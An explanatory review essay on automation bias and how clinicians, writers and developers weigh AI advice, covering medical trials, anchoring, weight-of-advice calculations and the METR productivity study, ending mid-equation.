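Doctors have used computerised decision aids for decades, and articles about medical AI often repeat that wrong advice from such systems increases errors by 26%. The number comes from *Automation Bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), which pooled a few experiments comparing clinicians given wrong advice with clinicians given none. In the pooled results, a wrong decision was 1.26 times as likely with the wrong advice as without it (risk ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

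The ratio therefore applies only to cases where the system is wrong. If unaided doctors would misjudge 40 of 100 such cases, doctors given the bad advice would misjudge about 50. This doesn't mean that doctors accept 26% of bad advice, or that a hospital with such a system makes 26% more mistakes. If the system is wrong in one case out of ten, the ten extra errors occur among 1,000 cases, and good advice on the other 900 may prevent many more errors than that.

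Experiments without an unaided group can produce much larger numbers. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice, so they can't be compared with the 26%.

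*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI support. Correct support made a right decision far more likely, and wrong support pushed accuracy below the baseline. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in whom electrocardiogram machines had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. In the other three quarters, clinicians presumably overruled the machine.

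Experience gave Dratsch's radiologists some protection, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also links it to lower reliance in pathology. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study in which computer-aided cancer detection made the best readers worse. The system raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating, a difference that an average over all readers would have hidden.

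Some of what researchers call automation bias may be deference to advice in general. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Roy and colleagues describe, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) compared the medical studies with aviation research and found that the bias increases with the difficulty of verifying the advice. A doctor with plenty of time may therefore still fail to check advice because the check is too hard. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* also lists workload, time pressure and confidence in the system among the conditions that make the bias more likely.

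### When errors become rare

As models improve, people who check their output come across errors less often. Research on visual search suggests that they will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays, and varied the share of pictures that contained one.

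| Pictures with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner, want stronger evidence before they report one, and get used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous response, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Training doesn't solve the problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half of the cases had one, and 30% when the cases were mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

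It can be sensible to want stronger evidence of error from a more reliable tool. Suppose an AI answer has an oddity that is ten times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. By Bayes' theorem, the answer is 53% likely to be wrong if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, but only 9% likely if the tool is wrong 1% of the time. A user who rejects answers that are probably wrong would therefore be right to reject this one from the first tool and accept it from the second.

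The last column of the table, which multiplies the other two, is more reassuring than the middle one because people missed far fewer targets in total when targets were rare, even though they missed a larger share of them. If a new model halves the number of errors in the same amount of work, more errors will get through only if people become more than twice as likely to miss each one. The total could also rise if people give the better model more work. At the rates in the table, people would miss 30 faulty documents out of 10,000 if 1% contained errors, compared with 16 out of 1,000 if 10% did.

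It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to written answers. Someone searching luggage for a hammer knows what a hammer looks like, but a lawyer reading an AI-written memo may not know what the error looks like until she finds it. It could be an invented case, a misread statute or an exception that doesn't exist. She can still catch invented cases, however rare they are, by looking up every citation.

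### Doctors given wrong answers by a language model

The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of the doctors were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

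Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

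These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the advice did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the model. The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than that.

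However, the trial had no group without AI, so we can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the lost benefit of good advice. Suppose that unaided doctors would have scored 70% on the three flawed cases, and that good advice raised this to 85% while bad advice lowered it to 57%. Bad advice would then have caused only 13 points of the 28-point gap, and the other 15 would be help that the doctors given bad advice never received. The trial does show that the quality of optional advice strongly affected trained doctors' answers, even though they had other references at hand.

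Half of the cases also contained planted errors, far more than a doctor would normally meet. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead used mistakes a model made on its own. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After rating whether each citation supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. This wasn't a randomised trial, so part of any improvement could come from seeing the question a second time.

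The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA could have helped or hurt only in cases where either it or the doctor, but not both, was right at first.

| | Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Doctor right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 110 of 171 | 31 of 48 |
| … where the doctor thought a citation supported CORA | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 |
| … where the doctor thought none did | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 |

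When CORA was wrong, doctors who had the right answer nearly always kept it if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if one did. The apparent support may not have caused all of this difference. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge the citations separately from the answer, but a doctor already inclined to accept the answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the citations.

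The doctors got 17 questions wrong by abandoning a right answer for CORA's wrong one, and 61 wrong by not accepting its right answer. By the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more often than the doctors were after seeing its advice. On these questions, underreliance caused more errors than overreliance, although the paper's title mentions only overreliance. With real patients, a doctor would often know things that the system doesn't, and so would have better reason to overrule it.

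Evidence from working clinics also shows considerable underreliance. In a trial that assigned clinics at random, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts from a language model. They judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and another 40 to be neutral. Clinicians disregarded 232 alerts, at least 150 of which the experts considered safe and appropriate, since only 82 were judged otherwise. Some clinicians may have had practical reasons, such as a patient who refused a test. The review doesn't show how often clinicians followed the unsafe alerts, which is the figure needed for comparison with the experiments.

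*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in another randomised trial. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which the paper takes as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't adopting its assessments directly. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but if the chatbot's assessments were mostly what a doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look alike however uncritically the doctors had read them.

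### From the cockpit to the chat window

A pilot can check an alarm against a gauge on the same panel, but a doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis gets several paragraphs of reasons and may have nothing at hand to check them against. In that case, she has to know the answer already or find it herself. The model's answer is also often part of her main task, whereas the automatic routine in the 1993 simulator ran in the background.

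This last difference is a reason to doubt that the attention explanation applies directly to language models, because Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when monitoring was people's only task. The doctors in Pakistan only had to diagnose, although they had a time limit, and bad advice still seems to have misled them. They may have been paying full attention but found the model's reasons convincing or lacked the knowledge to spot its errors. The trial is therefore good evidence that people also make commission errors with language models, but weak evidence for Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation that inattention causes them.

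The attention account may fit AI agents better. A programmer who starts an agent on an hour's work and answers email in the meantime is in much the same position as the people in the flight simulator. She has a competing task, the agent usually succeeds, and each success makes it easier not to check on it. This is an analogy, since the experiments with coding agents described earlier used short tasks to which people gave their full attention. To test it, researchers would have to follow people over weeks of ordinary use and record how often they checked on the agent.

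The finding about changing reliability is even harder to transfer, because people have to notice failures to learn from them. Language models are good at some tasks and poor at others, which by the 1993 result should keep their users alert. But if wrong answers look like right ones, a tool of uneven quality can seem steadily good. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the versatility of language models as one reason older measures of overreliance don't fit them well. A person monitoring a fuel gauge learns about one instrument doing one job, but someone who has seen a chatbot summarise 50 reports correctly may relax when she asks it to calculate a dose.

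The findings on omission errors also apply to language models mostly by analogy. For example, a model's contract review might list five risks and leave out a sixth, which the lawyer then misses as well. None of these trials with doctors measured such errors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies the idea to engineers who review AI-written lists of hazards, and suggests that they spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the listed hazards and the rest looking for missing ones. People may well prefer checking a list to searching for what it leaves out, but the percentages are Siddique's own estimate. An experiment could test for omission errors by giving some engineers an incomplete list and others none, then counting how many of the missing hazards each group found.

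A lecture published by NASA proposes another general rule, that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. By this rule, a model that writes a whole report should be more dangerous when wrong than one that only highlights doubtful passages. These trials each tested a single form of assistance, so they can't confirm the rule. They also don't show that language models cause more automation bias than older systems did. *Augmentation or erosion* calls such an increase a plausible concern, because assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves, but the studies it reviewed hadn't tested this directly. A fair test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis as a bare label and as a chatbot's argument.

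### How much monitoring would have been enough?

Complacency means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants, but most experiments measure only how many errors people missed. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*, Moray (2003) objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor, who looks at each instrument exactly as often as she should, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails.

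In Skitka's study, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds without an aid would catch about 50 of 100 such events. If an aid announced 94 of them, she would catch those and half of the other six, for a total of 97. To do as well without the aid, she would have to look about twice as often. Looking less when she has the aid is a reasonable way to save effort, even though she misses half of the events it fails to announce.

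Commission errors are less open to this objection. Each instruction from the aid to press a button was also a cue to check the gauges, and one glance at an accurate gauge would have exposed a wrong instruction. Students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, and it is hard to argue that this reflected an ideal amount of checking. But they were taking part for course credit and lost nothing by being wrong, so by the cost-benefit account they had little reason to check.

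A more convincing method is to decide in advance what people need to check, then record whether they check it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did this with a simulated life-support system, listing the readings needed to verify each diagnosis from an automated aid. People didn't check all the readings, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially few. This standard is demanding because it treats anything short of complete verification as complacency, even though complete verification may waste time if the aid is nearly always right and checking is slow.

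The Pakistani trial measured the quality of diagnoses, not how much checking the doctors did. A doctor who spent ten minutes with a textbook and still believed the wrong recommendation would have got the same score as one who accepted it at once. Chanda and colleagues come closer to distinguishing doctors who didn't check from those who checked and misjudged, because their doctors had to rate every citation before giving a final answer. In the 15 cases where doctors gave up a right answer after finding support for CORA's wrong one, they had at least had to consider the evidence. Telling them to monitor the system more closely would probably have helped little, because they misjudged what they read.

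## How strongly does an AI answer pull a person's own judgment?

Chanda and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so a doctor who gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one had to switch completely. When the answer is a number, such as a price or a probability, people can move part of the way towards the AI's figure, and researchers can measure how far.

### Anchors and advice

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. People watched it stop, judged whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than that percentage, and then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the correct answer, so any influence it had was an error.

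An AI's estimate is usually informative, so someone who moves towards it may be learning from it, and ignoring it could be the bigger mistake. We therefore can't treat movement towards the AI as evidence of bias until we know how far the person should have moved.

The usual measure is *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an analyst estimates that a project will cost $40 million, sees an AI tool's estimate of $60 million, and settles on $52 million. She moved $12 million of the $20 million between her first figure and the tool's, so her weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if the tool's estimate matches her first one. Averages can mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone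 moved halfway or from one in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* reviews research in which people move, on average, about 30% of the way towards advice, a weight of about 0.3. It also cites an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. These figures depend partly on how the weight is calculated. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a weight of 0.41 for a "personal AI" when it averaged individual weights, and 0.55 when it fitted one weighted average to the pooled forecasts. By the first method, the personal AI pulled no harder than a human expert, whose advice had a weight of 0.44.

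### What weight would be right?

The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that neither is systematically too high or too low. Let *h* be the typical size of the human's error (its standard deviation), *a* that of the AI's error, and *r* the correlation between the two. The weight on the AI that makes the final error smallest on average is

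(*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*).

| Human's typical error | AI's typical error | Best weight on the AI, errors unrelated | Best weight on the AI, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight for the AI's estimate is one half, which is the source of the common rule that people should go halfway. If the AI's errors are half the size of the person's, she should move 80% of the way toward its estimate. If their errors also overlap, her own estimate may add nothing, because it mostly repeats what the AI's estimate already contains, with more noise. The same reasoning applies to an expert using a poor tool. In the last row, the person is more accurate than the AI, and when their errors overlap she should ignore it completely.

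A person who goes halfway toward the AI's answer out of habit can end up less accurate than the AI alone. In the second row with unrelated errors, a person working alone has a typical error of 10. Giving the AI a weight of 0.3 reduces her error to 7.2, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 5.6. Both are large improvements, but she would have done better to copy the AI's answer, which has a typical error of 5. At the best weight of 0.8, her error would be 4.5.

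People don't seem to adjust enough for how informative an algorithm's advice is. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites research in which people gave an algorithm's forecast only slightly more weight when it was more informative relative to their own. In the paper's own experiment, on choosing a pension portfolio, most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but kept considerable weight on their first choice. They also often made changes the AI hadn't suggested.

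The pull also depends on what the person believed beforehand. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. On average, they moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it agreed with a belief they held strongly.

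Bayes' theorem implies nearly the opposite. Suppose the assistant displays "over 21" three times as often for people who are over 21 as for people who aren't. Someone who started at 50% should then go to 75%, a rise of 25 points, while someone who started at 5% should go to about 14%, a rise of only nine points. A person who is nearly sure is claiming to have strong evidence already, so a single contrary signal shouldn't shift her much.

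This could mean that confident people give in too easily when an AI contradicts them, or that their confidence was never justified. If a participant is wrong in a fifth of the cases where she answers "5%", she has good reason to revise her answer when the AI disagrees. Kovach and colleagues saw the same pattern whether or not they told participants how accurate the AI was, so uncertainty about the tool's quality can't be the whole explanation.

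### Pathologists and tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions*, by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, has the most detailed measurement of how strongly an AI answer pulls medical specialists' judgment. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually judge it by eye, and they often disagree.

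Each expert estimated 20 images alone, then the same 20 at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction shown. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real detection program, not a simulation with planted errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially overestimated or underestimated the rest.

The experts' estimates missed the true figure by about 14 percentage points on average when they worked alone and by 12 when they had the AI's help. To measure the AI's pull, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, with a weight of 0.44.

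Rosbach and colleagues treat the 0.44 as evidence of anchoring, but we would expect anyone who uses informative advice sensibly to give it a positive weight. By the formula above, a weight of 0.44 would be too low if the AI was clearly more accurate than the expert and too high if it was clearly less accurate. Their supplementary analysis is more informative because it separates good predictions from bad ones. The experts still moved towards predictions that were worse than their own first estimates, though less than they moved towards better ones. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to disregard the bad.

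Rosbach and colleagues found that the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. This could have been a reasonable response to time pressure, because the experts' own estimates also got worse. Their average error when they worked alone was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's errors also averaged about 13.6 points and were unrelated to the experts', the best weight on the AI would rise by a similar amount, from 0.50 to 0.56.

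They also counted how often the AI led an expert to overturn a correct judgment. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, the expert moved from the right side to the wrong one, where the AI's prediction also was. In another 29, the expert moved from the wrong side to the right one, again matching the AI. By this count, harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, even though the average error fell. This can happen because a move from 24% to 26% counts as a reversal, while a correction from 70% to 40% doesn't.

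The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so it depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI that was wrong in only 120 of them. They abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 12 assessments and corrected an initial error in 477. Those 12 are 0.2% of all assessments, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The lung trial's lower figure may be mainly because the AI was rarely wrong, rather than because the pathologists were more careful.

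### Would they have changed their minds anyway?

Pathologists who look at the same image twice often give different figures, even without an AI. In the tumour-cell experiment, everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group repeated the task without the AI. Some of the 38 reversals would therefore probably have happened without it. An expert who answered 22% at first and 28% two weeks later may have ignored the AI's answer of 35%.

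The weights have the same problem. Suppose the true percentages vary across images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each reading (the expert's first, the expert's second and the AI's) has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. If we fitted the same weighted combination to second readings that experts made without seeing the AI's prediction, that prediction would still get a weight of 0.42. The AI's reading and the expert's second reading both reflect the true percentage, so they remain correlated even after we account for the first reading.

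In practice, experts repeat some of their errors, because a pathologist who misidentifies a certain kind of cell will do so again. If half of the variation in each expert's errors repeated, the AI's weight would be 0.21 even if the experts couldn't see its answers. The measured weight of 0.44 probably includes some real pull from the AI, especially since the experts became more accurate, but measuring that pull would require a control group.

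Other medical experiments suggest that this correction can be large. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw an AI's suggestions with doctors whose AI ran hidden in the background. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors submitted the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and 40% if they couldn't. Without the hidden condition, all of the 57% might have looked like overreliance. The difference of about 17 points could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), since it comes from fewer than 100 consultations.

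People also abandon right answers that the AI supports. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and could change each diagnosis after seeing the AI's. They went from right to wrong in 46 of 1,300 assessments. In 33 of those, their first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so they can't have changed it to follow the AI.

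An AI's answer may keep its pull even after a person sees evidence against it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians who treated a series of fictitious patients. An AI had classified the patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment, though all were equally sensitive. The physicians saw how each patient responded, which should have revealed the error, but they struggled to detect it. This may be closer to classic anchoring than a single revised estimate is, because the label kept its influence after the physicians had better information. Some persistence is reasonable, however, since a few patients' results shouldn't overturn a classification they have good reason to trust.

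### Starting from a draft

People who ask a chatbot to write something rarely have a first version of their own, so researchers have no first estimate from which to calculate a weight of advice. Instead, they have to compare people who start from an AI draft with people who don't.

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write ad text with or without a language model. Some used the model as a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the content, while others used it as a "sounding board" that commented on what they had written themselves. Chen and Chan judged the ads' performance partly by how often people on social media clicked on them.

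Using the AI as a ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. Using it as a sounding board helped non-experts, whose ads became more like those of the experts. After analyzing the texts, Chen and Chan conclude that the ghostwriter's draft anchored people and so led to weaker ads.

Besides shifting a judgment along a scale, a draft can keep a person from considering other approaches. Someone writing an ad from scratch has to consider what kind to write, such as a joke, a customer's story or a comparison of prices. If she starts from a draft of one kind, her edits mostly improve that draft, and she may polish a joke for half an hour without ever considering the customer's story.

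This could hurt experts most. Suppose a writer working alone thinks of three ideas and develops the best one. If an expert's ideas are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10, the best of three will average 7.5. If a non-expert's range from 0 to 8, the best of three will average 6. If a model offers a draft that scores 6, a non-expert who stays with it does no worse on average, but an expert who does so loses 1.5 points. Using the model as a sounding board avoids this loss, because the writer chooses an idea before asking for comments.

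Another explanation for the weaker ads is that the experts recognised the draft was only adequate but left it mostly alone to save work. This effort substitution would make the final text resemble the draft, just as anchoring would. Paying writers well for quality could help separate the two explanations. Writers who were saving effort should then depart further from a mediocre draft, while anchored writers should still stay fairly close to it.

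Staying close to a draft can also be right. In the consultant experiment described earlier, people whose submissions departed further from GPT-4's drafts got lower grades on the shoe tasks. Language models have improved greatly since both experiments, so their drafts are better and an expert loses less by keeping them. Drafts could still narrow the options writers consider, because a better draft gives them even less reason to look for alternatives.

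AI suggestions may also affect what writers believe. *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues cited in *CoCo Matrix* (2024), asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggested continuations favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Some change of opinion was reasonable if the suggestions contained good arguments that the writers hadn't thought of. But a suggested half-sentence doesn't look like advice, so a writer may not think to evaluate it.

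### Too little weight

The strongest evidence that professionals can give AI too little weight comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists examined real patients' chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists, which can be wrong but is probably closer to the truth than one radiologist's opinion.

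The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the usual gap between their probability estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't make them more accurate on average. It also slowed them down slightly. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

This experiment also checked whether people change their judgments simply because they look at a case again, which the tumour-cell study did not. In one part, 33 radiologists saw each patient four times, at least two weeks apart, sometimes with the AI's prediction and sometimes without it. They moved towards the prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so looking again does not fully explain the pull.

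Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how radiologists combine the two sources. Their model uses odds, where a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The evidence from the AI is a ratio, which is how many times likelier its prediction is for a patient who has the condition than for one who doesn't. A person who reasons correctly multiplies her own odds by this ratio. The model allows people to depart from this:

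final odds = (AI's evidence)^*b* × (own odds)^*d*.

Correct reasoning means that *b* and *d* are both 1. In the version that fitted the data best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own opinion nearly its full weight and the AI's evidence only about a quarter of it. (These numbers can't be compared with the pathologists' 0.44, which is a share of a distance in percentage points.)

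In that version, the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and thinks a condition is 30% likely. The AI's prediction is six times as likely for patients who have the condition as for those who don't. If this evidence were independent of hers, her probability should rise to 72%. But if the AI mostly reacted to the same shadow, the ratio might be only 1.5 once what she already knows is taken into account, and she should go to 39%. With the estimated weights she goes to 43%, which is too high even though she gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence.

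Ignoring the overlap can even lead her to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has the condition and the AI predicts 30%. By itself, this is a reason to think the condition more likely than usual. But if she has seen a shadow that would normally lead the AI to predict 60%, the 30% is a reason to doubt that the shadow means much. She should then lower her estimate, but if she ignores the overlap, she will raise it.

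The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own made it point in the wrong direction. Radiologists who saw the AI's evidence became less accurate in those cases. They became more accurate in about 25% of assessments, where treating the evidence as independent understated what it added, and slightly less accurate in the rest. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, which explains how radiologists could respond to a good tool without benefiting from it. It also means that urging them to trust the AI more would be risky. In the researchers' model, someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight always benefits from it, but someone who counts the same evidence twice may not.

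The estimates depend on the model. In a version that takes full account of the overlap, *b* is 0.53 instead of 0.26, but that version fits the data less well. The radiologists may also have had reasons to discount a tool that was new to them, though few called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so a lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation.

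Distrust of a new tool may fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They rejected only 2 or 3% of its negative findings throughout. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

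Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the drop could reflect either learning or automation bias. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the flags were false. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. According to a meta-analysis they cite, similar systems find 88% of clots and clear 86% of scans without one. If one patient in ten had a clot, such a system would flag 88 real clots and 126 false ones per 1,000 scans, and a radiologist who rejected only 12% of the flags would be accepting far too many. The hospital's system was presumably better than that, since radiologists confirmed 70% of its flags even in the first year. During the study, its developers also improved how it displayed findings, which could have made radiologists more willing to accept them.

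### Doctors with AI and AI alone

People who give too little weight to a better source do worse with its help than the source does alone, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they rejected good recommendations. Several trials have found the same result with doctors using language models.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access therefore gained about an eighth of what they would have gained by copying the model's answers.

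The physicians may have given the model's advice too little weight. Another explanation is that some never saw its advice on the whole case, because they barely used it or asked it only narrow questions. The task also suited the model, because a written case already contains the facts that a doctor would normally have to gather by questioning and examining the patient, and then sort.

Later trials have found larger benefits for doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

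In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that AI working independently will probably provide better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI. They think a doctor's involvement lowers the AI's performance. *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, also reports a reply from John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association. Whyte objects that some of the studies they cite are only simulations and that others contradict their conclusion. He also points to research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

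The radiologists' results support part of Emanuel and Khosla's argument. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. But when the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better alone than the AI did. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if missed diagnoses are serious enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. A perfect combination of radiologists and AI would have been more accurate than either, though only slightly more accurate than the AI.

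That calculation used a classifier from 2019. With a stronger model, there would presumably be fewer cases in which a radiologist does better, and giving the AI too little weight would do more harm. Information that only the doctor has, such as a symptom the patient mentioned on the way out, would still be useful.

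## Why does work with AI seem faster than it is?

An AI tool takes up time as well as saving it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment worked slightly more slowly when they could see the AI's predictions. To know whether a tool has saved time overall, a person needs to know how long the same work would have taken without it, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can estimate this for a group of people by randomly choosing which tasks they do with AI, and can then compare the result with how much time those people believed AI had saved them.

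### Developers who thought they were faster

For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

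On the tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial is still the best test of whether professionals notice how AI affects their speed, but these models are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much today's tools slow people down or speed them up.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
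|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Estimated by the developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. To calculate it, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F*,

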